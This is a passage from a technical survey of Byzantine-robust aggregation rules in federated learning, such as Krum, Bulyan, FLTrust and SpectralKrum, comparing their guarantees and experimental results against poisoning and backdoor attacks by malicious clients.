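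Clipping around the last aggregate does not by itself avoid the lower bound, because the server still ignores which client sent each update. Without momentum, centred clipping lost significant accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the small shift, as the other rules did. The researchers then tested momentum with 25 clients, 11 of them malicious in the short reversal and 5 in the other attacks. Momentum generally improved every rule, including Krum, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to unattacked training under both the shift and the reversal.

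However, every client receives the model each round, so it can recover the guess v by subtracting one model from the next and dividing by the learning rate. Malicious clients can then send v plus a push of length τ, always in the same direction, and the server will not shorten it. If the honest updates are within τ of v, the aggregate settles at a distance of fτ/(n−f) from the honest mean, or τ/4 for 5 malicious clients out of 25. When τ is close to the honest spread, this offset is much smaller than the 1.25 spreads that Krum would accept, but it never averages out over the rounds.

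*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) introduced ROP, an attack aimed at centred clipping. In one group of twelve CIFAR-10 configurations, ROP left accuracy between 18% and 58%. Accuracy was lower than under the short reversal in all twelve and lower than under the small shift in nine. The near-perfect results of 2021 were therefore partly due to the attacks used, which predated the defence.

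Centred clipping is also hard to tune. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* points out that choosing τ requires knowing the variance of the honest gradients. In its experiments, raising β to 0.99 protected centred clipping against the small shift but made it perform far worse against clients that trained on wrong labels.

### Differences that time does not average out

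Momentum averages a client's updates only with that client's earlier updates. If a hospital treats mostly elderly patients, all its gradients reflect this, and so does their running average. Suppose that sampling noise and heterogeneity each contribute a spread of 1, for a total of √2 ≈ 1.41. Momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the total to 1.03, and no value of β brings it below 1. The deviation that Krum accepts therefore falls by about a quarter, whereas it would fall by a factor of 4.4 if sampling noise were the only source of spread.

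*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared eight robust rules under five attacks. Every rule lost a lot of accuracy when clients held different kinds of data, and some failed even without malicious clients.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) designed the mimic attack for this situation in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. All malicious clients copy the update of one honest client. The server cannot reject the copies without rejecting a genuine update, and the copied client's data gain far too much influence. The table gives test accuracy on MNIST in percent. The runs without an attack used 20 clients and a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others, while the mimic runs used 25 clients, 5 of them malicious.

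| Clients' data | Attack | Averaging | Krum | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | None | 98.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| Different | None | 98.8 | 89.9 | 98.8 |
| Similar | Mimic | 93.2 | 90.4 | 93.2 |
| Different | Mimic | 92.7 | 37.3 | 91.5 |

An attack that hardly affects averaging cuts Krum's accuracy by more than half. When each client holds examples of only some digits, no client's update represents all the digits, but Krum still selects a single update.

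### Averaging random groups of clients

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy in the same paper. Before applying Krum, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s and replaces each group with its average. If the honest clients are split evenly between 1 and −1, about half of the averages of random pairs are 0, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are −1, so Krum returns the mean of 0, which it cannot do without bucketing.

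Averaging honest updates in groups of s divides the variance between them by s, whether that variance comes from noise or from heterogeneity. But one malicious client is enough to contaminate a group, so the malicious share can also rise by a factor of s. The theorem for Krum sets s so that this share stays below a quarter. Groups of two are therefore possible only if fewer than an eighth of the clients are malicious. Within that range, the squared error shrinks in proportion to the share of malicious clients, the best possible order, which Krum alone does not achieve.

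The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how averaging updates in pairs changes the deviation Krum accepts. With 4 malicious clients out of 40, Krum accepts a deviation of up to 1.09 times the spread of the original updates. Pairing leaves 20 averages, of which at most 4 are contaminated, and lowers this limit to 0.88 times the original spread. With 8 malicious clients, pairing can raise the limit from 1.27 to 1.68 times the original spread. The estimates for pairing treat every contaminated average as fully controlled by the attackers, which overstates their power because they cannot predict the groups.

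### Averaging each update with its neighbours

Allouah and colleagues object that the random grouping reduces variance only on average and weakens the worst case. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the n−f updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then applies Krum to the n averages.

In the running example, the honest clients send 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.7, and the malicious ones send 10 and −10. The five nearest updates to any honest update are the five honest updates, so mixing replaces each of them with their mean, 1.04, and Krum returns that value. The method is less effective against attackers who stay close to the honest updates. If both malicious clients send 0.5, Krum returns 0.64 after mixing, compared with 0.5 before.

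Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule has robustness coefficient κ, adding mixing gives a coefficient of at most

8f/(n−f) · (κ+1).

Mixing greatly improves Krum's proven upper bound when attackers are rare. With one malicious client in 1,000, the bound falls from 5.83 to 0.055. The Multi-Krum bound of Bareilles and colleagues is about 1.09 in that case. With 39 clients, however, mixing improves Krum's bound only if at most 3 are malicious. If 9 are malicious, the bound with mixing is 22, worse than the 8.3 for Krum alone.

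The experiments went well beyond the range where the theorem guarantees an improvement. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and gave the clients extremely different mixtures of digits. All runs used momentum with β = 0.9. The table shows the best percentage accuracy reached during 800 rounds. Averaging without attackers reached 98.0.

| Attack | Krum | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
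|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Short reversal | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Wrong labels | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Reversed signs | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Mimic | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

The column for Krum alone is strong evidence that momentum is not enough when clients' data differ, since two of the attacks reduced the model's accuracy to chance. Mixing helped under every attack, but in the worst case accuracy was still 28 points below that of unattacked training. The table records the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been worse.

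Bucketing gave less consistent results. Its accuracy under the short reversal had a standard deviation of about 16 points between runs. When the researchers combined it with the geometric median instead of Krum, the worst result across the five attacks fell from 57.9% to 39.8%. The trade-off between variance and malicious share would predict roughly this, because contaminated groups are common when almost a quarter of the clients are malicious.

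### The error that no averaging removes

Some error remains under any method, because a server cannot always tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. This also limits training as a whole, as the earlier case of 30 clients at 0 and nine at 1 shows. Suppose that each client's loss on a one-parameter model is lowest at that client's value, with a gradient equal to the model's distance from it. The honest clients' average loss is then lowest at 0 if the nine clients at 1 are malicious, and at 0.3 if nine of the 30 clients at 0 are malicious instead.

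Each client behaves the same way in every round, so memory does not help, and there is no sampling noise to remove. The best compromise is 0.15, which leaves a gradient of 0.15 in either case. The heterogeneity G in the second case is 0.46, so the remaining gradient is about a third of G. For general n and f, the same argument shows that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

f/(4(n−2f)) · G².

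This is the floor of order (f/n)G² that Allouah and colleagues cite from earlier work, and mixing followed by Krum matches its order. The floor disappears if one setting of the parameters suits every client. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach an exact optimum despite attackers, because the differences between honest gradients shrink to zero as the model approaches it. A model with enough parameters to fit everyone's data may satisfy this condition, but no model can if clients want different answers to the same question.

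Research from 2025 and 2026 has refined these limits without removing them. Bareilles and colleagues prove that when fewer than a third of clients are malicious, Multi-Krum with m = n−f has a robustness coefficient of at least 4f/(n−2f), four times the minimum for any rule. Their upper bound on the coefficient stays above 1 however rare attackers become, so it remains open whether Multi-Krum without mixing can achieve a coefficient of the same order as that minimum.

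Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, measure a rule's error against a different target, the geometric median of the honest updates. They divide this error by the uncertainty that any server faces about where that median lies, and prove that for Krum this ratio has no constant upper bound. The result is consistent with the bounds based on the spread of the honest updates, because those updates can be far apart while the location of their median is almost certain. Their own algorithm keeps the ratio below 2√d, where d is the number of model parameters, but this limit is still about 566 for a model with 80,000 parameters. In tests with ten clients holding different data, one of them malicious, the algorithm reached over 78% accuracy in every setting.

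*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* adapts momentum to clients that compress their updates to save bandwidth. It estimates the gradient using two layers of momentum. Such estimates can reduce noise from sampling and compression, but the floor from heterogeneity applies even when every client sends its exact gradient.

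## The view that the server needs other tests besides distance

Reducing the noise among honest updates shrinks the region in which a malicious update can hide, but an attacker can still choose any point inside it. The server cannot tell from distance alone whether a deviation lies in one parameter, points backwards or recurs in every round. Some researchers therefore want the server to use other tests, which examine each parameter separately, limit the length of updates, compare them with trusted data, look for the directions in which they vary most, or sort them into groups. Each test blocks some attacks, but an attacker who knows the test can usually pass it with a weaker or differently shaped update.

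### Checking every parameter

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan in the same paper as the single-coordinate attack. It has two steps:

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected n−2f updates.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n−4f values closest to that median.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f+3 clients, so fewer than a quarter may be malicious, whereas Krum tolerates almost half. With that many clients, the first step selects at least 2f+3 updates. At most f of them are malicious, so the median on every coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. (Krum's last run in the first step has only 2f+1 updates to choose from, two fewer than its own guarantee needs. The later version by El-Mhamdi and colleagues selects two fewer updates, which removes the problem.)

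With 39 clients, 9 of them malicious, Bulyan selects 21 updates and averages the three values closest to the median on each coordinate. If all nine copies from the single-coordinate attack are selected, the server has nine values at 379s and 12 honest ones on the targeted coordinate, where s is the standard deviation of honest values. The median is the second-highest honest value, and the values closest to it are also honest. The attack therefore moves the parameter by roughly 1s instead of 379s.

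El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that on every coordinate, the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest update is O(σ/√d), where σ is the spread of the honest updates. Since σ is s√d, this bound is a constant multiple of s, so how far an attacker can shift one parameter no longer grows with the size of the model. The proof assumes the noise is divided evenly among the coordinates. Attackers can shift a parameter further when honest clients disagree more about it.

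Bulyan withstood the single-coordinate attack in the 2018 experiments, with 9 malicious clients out of 39. However, it uses so few values per coordinate that its output is noisier than an average, which slows training when nobody is attacking. The slowdown became small once each client used about 24 images per update on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10.

The attack in those experiments was designed against rules that measure distance. The small shift from *A Little Is Enough* works much better against Bulyan, because it stays within the honest range on every coordinate. Suppose the nine malicious clients shift every parameter by one spread. Krum accepts deviations of up to 1.3 spreads in this case, so nearly all the copies get through the first step. On a typical coordinate, about ten of the 12 selected honest values lie below the malicious value and two above it, so the median is one of the nine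 identical malicious values. The two values closest to it are also copies, so Bulyan returns the full shift. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens on about 59% of coordinates, and part of the shift gets through on the others. This explains how Bulyan could lose half its accuracy to an attack that moves no parameter unusually far.

### Limiting the length of updates

Clipping does little to protect Krum from the single-coordinate attack. It works better with averaging, where it limits how far each client can move the result. Suppose the server clips updates to the typical length of an honest update and averages them, and 9 of 39 clients send vectors of that length pointing against the true gradient. They reverse the average only if the gradient is shorter than about 0.31 spreads. Against Krum, the same clients can reverse the update when the gradient is up to about 1.3 spreads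 long.

The limit applies to each round, however, so attackers can still push in the same direction every time, as they can with centred clipping.

Most tests of clipping concern backdoors, which attackers often plant by sending a greatly enlarged update. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The server drew 30 clients per round, always including one malicious client that tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the clipping threshold. The attacker trained a backdoored model within a small distance of the current one, then enlarged the update until it just met the threshold.

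In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A length threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A threshold of 5 did not stop it, although adding a little random noise to the result helped. Sun and colleagues warn that an attacker might do more harm within the permitted length by constructing the worst update directly instead of enlarging a trained one.

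Later results vary considerably by task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a threshold of 10 reduced a backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without harming the main task. On three tasks using Reddit comments, the same threshold left success rates of 60% to 70%. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that clipping and noise strong enough to defeat the paper's backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

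Clipping works only if an attack requires longer updates than honest clients send. *FTA* (2023) narrows this difference with a backdoor that needs a much shorter update. In its tests, the server recalculated the clipping threshold each round from the average length of the updates, after discarding the longest and shortest. On three image datasets, this weakened earlier attacks more than the new backdoor. On a fourth dataset, of handwritten characters, the new backdoor took longer to establish but eventually worked more than 98% of the time.

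### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server can judge direction only if it has some idea of the right one. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect about 100 clean training examples, which they call the root dataset. In each round:

1. The server trains on the root dataset, as a client would, and obtains its own update, g₀.
2. It gives each client's update a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between that update and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative.
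3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

An update that points away from g₀ therefore has no influence, and a very long update has no more influence than a short one in the same direction. Cao and colleagues tested this with 100 clients whose data differed moderately, 20 of them malicious. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 in percent.

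| Attack | Averaging | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 54 | 18 |
| Fang attack designed for Krum | 24 | 90 | 18 |
| Fang attack designed for the trimmed mean | 81 | 51 | 20 |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90 | 58 | 20 |

In the last attack, the attacker knew the server's update and all the honest ones, and searched for the malicious updates that would most reverse the aggregate. Even with 60% of the clients malicious, the error on MNIST stayed at 4%, the same as for averaging without an attack. The search was approximate, so a better attack may exist. In a variant of the defence where the server also included its own update in the average, with a full trust score of 1, the adaptive attack raised the error on MNIST to 94%.

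A rough calculation shows that attackers can still do harm under FLTrust. Suppose the noise in every honest update, and in g₀, is twice as long as the true gradient. An honest update then has a cosine of only about 0.2 with g₀. An attacker who knows the true gradient can match that cosine with a noise-free update whose component perpendicular to the gradient is 89% as long as the whole update. If a fifth of the clients do this, the aggregate contains the full true gradient plus a harmful perpendicular component 0.4 times as long. In the same situation, Krum would accept a harmful component about 2.6 times as long as the gradient, so FLTrust reduces the harm considerably, but attackers can repeat the attack in every round.

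Later tests of FLTrust differ on how much this matters. Min-Max did it fairly little harm in *XFED*, but in *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that the same attack cut accuracy from 80.6% to 53.4% when only 10% of clients were malicious, and to 19.0% when 60% were. Their clients sent gradients from single batches of data, which are noisy, and noise weakens the trust score, as in the calculation above. The researchers were also presenting a rival defence, so they had less reason to tune FLTrust carefully.

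#### What the trusted data cost

The lower limits on error in the previous section assumed that the server sees only the clients' updates. If 30 clients send 0 and nine send 1, a server that also has a few trusted examples has some evidence about which answer is right. This is why FLTrust can work even when most clients are malicious, which no rule based only on comparing clients can do.

A hundred examples are often cheap to collect. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a dataset, and suggest paying people to label images. The examples cannot replace the clients, since a model trained only on them had an error of 21% on MNIST, compared with 5% for FLTrust. The examples must also be free of poisoned data and reasonably similar to the clients' data overall. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) object in *SpectralKrum* that servers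 coordinating many phones often have no labelled data, and that collecting some undermines the privacy that motivated federated learning.

FLTrust's theorem holds for any number of malicious clients, but it makes stronger assumptions. The loss must have a single bowl-shaped minimum, each round must use one training step, and client and server data must come from the same distribution. The remaining error is proportional to √(d/N), where d is the number of model parameters and N is the number of trusted examples. For a classifier with 431,080 parameters and 100 trusted examples, this factor is about 66, so the guarantee is weak even for a small neural network.

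*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also derives a reference direction from trusted data, but turns each update towards it instead of discarding those that point the wrong way. The proof covers neural networks, clients with different data and rounds in which only some clients take part. The method still depends on a clean dataset at the server.

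#### Testing the loss itself

Trusted data also allow the server to test what an update does to the model. In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), the server measures the loss of each client's model on the trusted data and ranks the models from lowest loss to highest. It starts with the best model and averages in the next one as long as this lowers the loss. The server does not need to know f. The resulting model performs at least as well on the trusted data as the best honest client's, so a malicious update can be selected only if it does little measurable harm on those data.

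The experiments used ten clients and ran for 50 rounds, with attacks starting in the tenth. When eight of the clients trained on wrong labels, no rule that trusts the majority could be expected to work. In that setting, with mild differences between the clients' data, FedGreed averaged 96.8% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 32.4% for Multi-Krum and 31.4% for Krum.

The method failed when clients held very different data and attackers added random noise to their updates. With three malicious clients, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.2%, about the same as guessing, while Multi-Krum reached 23.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, the method reached 19.4% and Multi-Krum 79.8%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with examples of only a few classes may make so little progress on the server's data that its model looks no better than a noisy one.

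The server in these tests also had 5,000 trusted labelled examples, half of each dataset's test images, which is far more than FLTrust needs. The malicious clients acted independently and did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew about the loss test could train a model that does well on ordinary data but contains a backdoor, which the test would detect only if the trusted data included the trigger.

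### Looking for the main directions of variation

When malicious clients coordinate, their updates all deviate in the same direction, whereas the noise in honest updates points in a different direction for each client. Distances do not show this pattern, but a server can look for it with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the updates vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on.

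This test makes attackers easier to detect when they send copies of the same update. In a large model with independent noise, a direction of honest variation contains roughly the noise of one client, while the attackers' shared direction contains the deviations of all f attackers. Their shared deviation becomes the main direction of variation once it is longer than about 1/√f spreads. For 9 attackers among 39 clients, that is a third of a spread, compared with the 1.3 spreads that Krum accepts. The choice of test makes little difference to a lone attacker, whose limit is about one spread under either.

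Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used this idea in DnC (divide-and-conquer), proposed in the same paper as Min-Max and Min-Sum. The server projects the updates onto the leading direction and removes those that lie farthest along it. The calculation above assumes that honest clients differ only through noise. If half the clients are hospitals with elderly patients, their updates also share a direction, and the server may remove them and miss a smaller malicious push. An attacker who knows the leading directions can also choose a harmful update that looks normal along them.

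To make this harder, the server in SpectralKrum keeps the last 50 aggregates and finds the main directions in which they vary. It projects the clients' updates onto those directions and runs Krum on the projections. It then discards any selected update with an unusually large component outside those directions and averages the remaining selected updates.

Tripathi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 in seven scenarios, one without an attack, over more than 56,000 training rounds in total. The 100 clients held very different data, and the server drew ten of them in each round. The table gives the average accuracy during training, in percent, with two malicious clients per round. The "steering" attack imitates honest updates along the main directions and limits its component outside them.

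| Rule | No attack | Wrong labels | Min-Max | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 27.3 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Bulyan | 39.0 | 37.3 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| DnC | 51.6 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.1 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 49.7 |

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that SpectralKrum is competitive against attacks that move updates detectably outside the normal directions, but offers little advantage against wrong labels and Min-Max, where malicious updates stay within them. The results are less favourable than they conclude, because in all seven scenarios DnC did better than SpectralKrum and Multi-Krum did about as well or better. SpectralKrum also took 1.3 seconds to combine the updates in each round, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

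Most of these attacks were too weak to show which defences worked better. SpectralKrum was more accurate under five of the six attacks than with no attack, and Krum's accuracy hardly changed because the differences between clients had already made it poor. Steering did not harm DnC either, although it was designed to evade such filters. The researchers left out a stronger attack on DnC, in which malicious clients optimise their updates together, because they considered that much coordination unrealistic. They also acknowledge that an attacker who tracks the server's directions in real time might defeat SpectralKrum. Bulyan was tested with only ten clients, although it needs at least 11 to withstand two malicious ones.

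#### The cost of looking in every direction

Some filters based on directions of variation have strong guarantees on how far any attack can bias the result, but they need a lot of computation in large models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues rule out such methods because the computation tends to grow at least with the square of the number of parameters. Practical versions reduce it by dividing the parameters into chunks and filtering each chunk independently.

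Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena exploit this shortcut in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) with an attack called HIDRA, which biases the result in each chunk separately. The biases add up across chunks, much as small differences on many coordinates add up to a large distance. If a filter allows a deviation of length b in each chunk, then 80,000 parameters split into 80 chunks of 1,000 allow a total deviation of √80·b, or about nine times b. The paper shows mathematically and in experiments that the total bias comes close to the theoretical maximum and degrades the model. The guarantee for the full filter still holds, but it does not protect a server that filters in chunks.

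### Estimating the number of attackers and grouping updates

Krum, Bulyan and most related defences need a value for f, which a real server rarely knows. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, propose ArKrum, which estimates it. For each client, the server sorts the distances to all the others, discards extreme ones, finds where the remaining distances jump, and treats the clients beyond the jump as malicious. It then uses these estimates to compute Krum scores and averages the selected update with its nearest neighbours.

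The tests of ArKrum used MNIST and a collection of tweets, with 100 clients, 48 of them malicious, the most that Krum allows. When attackers sent large random vectors or added random noise, ArKrum did about as well as Multi-Krum, which was given the correct number of malicious clients, f. When attackers trained on wrong labels, every version of Krum failed, including ArKrum. Plain averaging still worked in one of these wrong-label tests, on MNIST with data that differed between clients.

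ArKrum fails here because it estimates f from distances, and updates trained on wrong labels are about as far from honest updates as honest updates are from each other, so there is no jump in the distances to detect. Colluding attackers may also exploit the estimate. Each client gets its own estimate of f, and the higher it is, the fewer distances the server adds up for that client's score. Attackers who send copies of one update create a jump right after their own group, which could give them a high estimate and a very low score. Yang and Imam did not test this and leave stealthy and coordinated attacks to future work.

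EnCAgg drops the assumption that most clients are honest, but the server has to know at least two clients that certainly are. The method works as follows:

1. The server projects all the updates onto their two main directions of variation.
2. It uses a distance between two of the known honest clients as a radius, and groups updates that connect to one another through gaps no longer than that radius.
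3. It keeps the group that contains the known honest clients or lies nearest to them, and removes members that are too far from every known honest client.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of this group. They serve as stepping stones to scattered honest updates that the first grouping left out.
5. The server groups the updates again, discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the honest group.

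On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, EnCAgg kept its accuracy above 80% under three attacks, even when 60% of the clients were malicious. Krum's accuracy fell below 18% under the same conditions. Known honest clients thus serve the same purpose as FLTrust's trusted examples, but the server does not need to hold any data.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against EnCAgg. The attacker knows the rule and all the honest updates, keeps the malicious updates close to the honest ones along the two directions in which updates vary most, and places the harmful part at right angles to both. With 10% of clients malicious, EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5%, but this is weak evidence for the defence because plain averaging also reached 95.5%. The result with 60% malicious is better evidence, since EnCAgg kept 94.7% accuracy while the other defences fell to between 70% and 76%. If many attackers push in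 the same hidden direction, it can become one of the two main directions, which makes the push visible.

The protection is weaker when attackers are few or clients' data differ a lot. The harmful direction can then go undetected if updates vary less along it than along the two directions the server examines. The paper's own analysis allows for this, since its limit on the squared distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one includes the term 2(n−1)(d−2)λ₂, where λ₂ is the variance along the second main direction. The permitted distance can therefore grow with √d, as the permitted change to a single parameter can under Krum.

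### What each test leaves open

The last column combines attacks that researchers have carried out with ones that follow from how the test works.

| Defence | What it checks | What it assumes | Tested by its designers against an attacker who knew it? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan | Each coordinate, after repeated Krum | n ≥ 4f+3 and a known f | No | A small shift in every parameter |
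| Clipping | Length | A gap between honest and harmful lengths | Yes, in the test by Sun and colleagues | Backdoors that need only short updates; a steady push within the limit |
| FLTrust | Direction relative to trusted data | About 100 clean, representative examples | Yes | A sideways push, especially when updates are noisy |
| FedGreed | Loss on trusted data | Clean, representative examples (5,000 in its tests) | No | Random noise when clients' data differ greatly; probably backdoors |
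| SpectralKrum | Directions in which past aggregates varied | A mostly clean history and a known f | Partly | Harm within the normal directions, as with wrong labels |
| Strong filters applied in chunks | Directions of variation within each chunk | That separate checks protect the whole update | Not applicable | HIDRA, which adds up the bias from all the chunks |
| ArKrum | A jump in the sorted distances | Malicious updates far from honest ones | No | Wrong labels; probably coordinated copies |
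| EnCAgg | Groups along two main directions | At least two clients known to be honest | Yes | A push outside both directions, especially by a few attackers |

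## The view that deployed systems face a weaker attacker

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker controlled between a tenth and a half of the clients and could make them send any vector. This would be much harder to do with a popular phone app. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of its clients. The paper concludes that simple defences are enough to protect federated learning on this scale. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which knows such systems well but has an interest in their reputation.

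### How many clients an attacker could control

An attacker who wants to send crafted updates has to take over the training software on each device. It is easier to poison only the data on a device and let the genuine software compute the update. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could reach at most about 0.1% of clients by poisoning data and 0.01% by crafting updates.

Most attacks on Krum need crafted updates. Someone who only changes the training data cannot send the honest mean with one parameter altered, because there may be no data that produce this update. Such an attacker also never sees the model in training, since apps use a separate copy for predictions.

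The estimates come from surveys and a discussion among experts, not from counts of malicious clients in any deployed system. An economic argument supports them. At about $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5 million in hardware alone. The attacker would also have to evade abuse detection and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that criminals could make more money from the same access by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. The economic argument is less convincing for a rival company or a government, which could easily afford the phones, and Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves suggest that a competitor might want to make a service slightly less accurate.

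The percentages are also harder to rely on in small systems. The paper treats about 1,000 clients or more as a realistic size for training across devices. A single attacker among 1,000 clients is 0.1% of the total, ten times the estimate for crafted updates.

### What random sampling does to an attack

A server that trains a model across phones samples only a small fraction of them in each round. If it samples 100 phones and 0.1% of all phones are malicious, the chance that a round includes no malicious phones is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%.

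| Malicious clients in a round of 100 | 0.1% malicious overall | 0.01% malicious overall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.5% of rounds | 1.0% of rounds |
| At least two | 0.46% of rounds | 0.005% of rounds |

Attacks that rely on several identical updates are therefore rarely possible. Even if 0.1% of clients are malicious, two or more attackers take part in the same round only about once in 215 rounds. If a lone attacker sends −0.1 times the honest mean, Krum selects it only while the gradient is shorter than about 0.9 spreads, compared with three spreads when 11 of 25 clients send the same update. Choosing f is also easy, since a server that sets f = 2 will face more than two attackers only about once in 6,600 rounds.

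Krum accepts a deviation of up to about one standard deviation from a single malicious client, so an attacker doesn't need copies to get past it. Suppose each malicious client shifts every parameter by just under one standard deviation whenever the server draws it. If Krum selects the shifted update each time, the model moves by an average of about 0.095 standard deviations per round. Under averaging, it moves by only 0.001, because one update in a thousand contains the shift. Sampling makes the attack rarer under both rules, but Krum still gives the attacker about 95 times as much influence as averaging does.

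This calculation favours the attacker, since a lone client rarely knows the honest mean well enough to be selected every time.

### Simulations with realistic shares

Real federated datasets are proprietary, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated large systems with public data. They divided FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) among 34,000 clients, Purchase among 5,000 and CIFAR-10 among 1,000. The server drew 25 or 50 clients per round. The table gives accuracy in percent when the server simply averaged the updates.

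| Dataset | No attack | Wrong labels, 0.1% malicious | Crafted updates, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for wrong labels and 2 for crafted updates.

Each attacker in the middle column trained on 20,000 or 50,000 wrongly labelled examples, while an honest client typically had between 20 and 50. Despite this advantage, the attackers reduced the model's accuracy only slightly.

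The last column is weaker evidence for averaging than it appears. The attackers made their updates arbitrarily large, and the paper acknowledges that a single such update stops all further learning. It also defines accuracy under attack as the highest accuracy in any round. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round, the first attacker would appear after about 200 of the 500 rounds on average. The figures therefore probably show the model's accuracy before the first attacker appeared. A server that kept old versions could recover that model, but averaging did not withstand the attack.

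The results for simple defences are more convincing. The researchers tested clipping to a fixed length, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum against existing attacks and a new one, which trains the model to do worse on ordinary data and then scales the update to suit the server's aggregation rule. At the shares of malicious clients estimated to be realistic, no attack reduced accuracy by more than about one percentage point under any of the three defences. In most settings, the loss stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. When 0.1% of clients sent crafted updates for 5,000 rounds, accuracy did not fall under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than 5 points under clipping.

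Clipping also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum. In a large deployment with 5,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum computes about 12.5 million distances. The server can defend against poisoned data by limiting how many examples each client may use. Wrong labels had a negligible effect on all the robust rules when the attackers had at most 100 times as many examples as an average honest client.

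Shejwalkar and colleagues left Krum itself out of the attack tests because it performed so badly without an attacker. On CIFAR-10, it reached 46.9% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for averaging and 86.2% for Multi-Krum. The drop of about 40 points from averaging is four times the largest loss in the table above. If attackers are as rare as the paper estimates, an operator has little reason to choose Krum.

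Some of the small losses under averaging are still serious by the standard the paper uses to motivate its work. It says that a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially and could go unnoticed, because the operator doesn't know what accuracy to expect.

### Attackers who can only change labels

If attackers cannot craft updates, averaging may even be safer than a robust rule. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that follow the training procedure exactly but have wrong labels. One of its examples is email users who mark spam as legitimate to mislead a shared filter.

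Let δ be the share of malicious clients and A the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and the honest mean. If the server averages all the gradients, malicious clients can move the result at most δA from the honest mean. An attacker who crafts updates can make A as large as they like, so this bound gives no protection against them. Wrong labels have a more limited effect. Peng and colleagues prove that in softmax regression, a single-layer classifier, the inputs limit the length of the gradient whatever the labels are.

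A robust rule's error depends instead on how much the honest clients differ. If each client holds examples of only one class, an honest gradient can be as far from the mean as a poisoned one. With 10% of clients malicious and A equal to the honest spread, the error from averaging is at most 0.1 times that spread, while the error of the single update that Krum returns is typically equal to the spread.

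Peng and colleagues prove that averaging leaves a squared gradient of order δ²A². No method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error of a lower order when A is no larger than the greatest distance between an honest gradient and the honest mean. Their bounds for the trimmed mean and for FABA, another robust rule, have the same order when attackers are rare. However, the bound for the trimmed mean grows without limit as δ approaches a half, and the bound for FABA does so as δ approaches a third.

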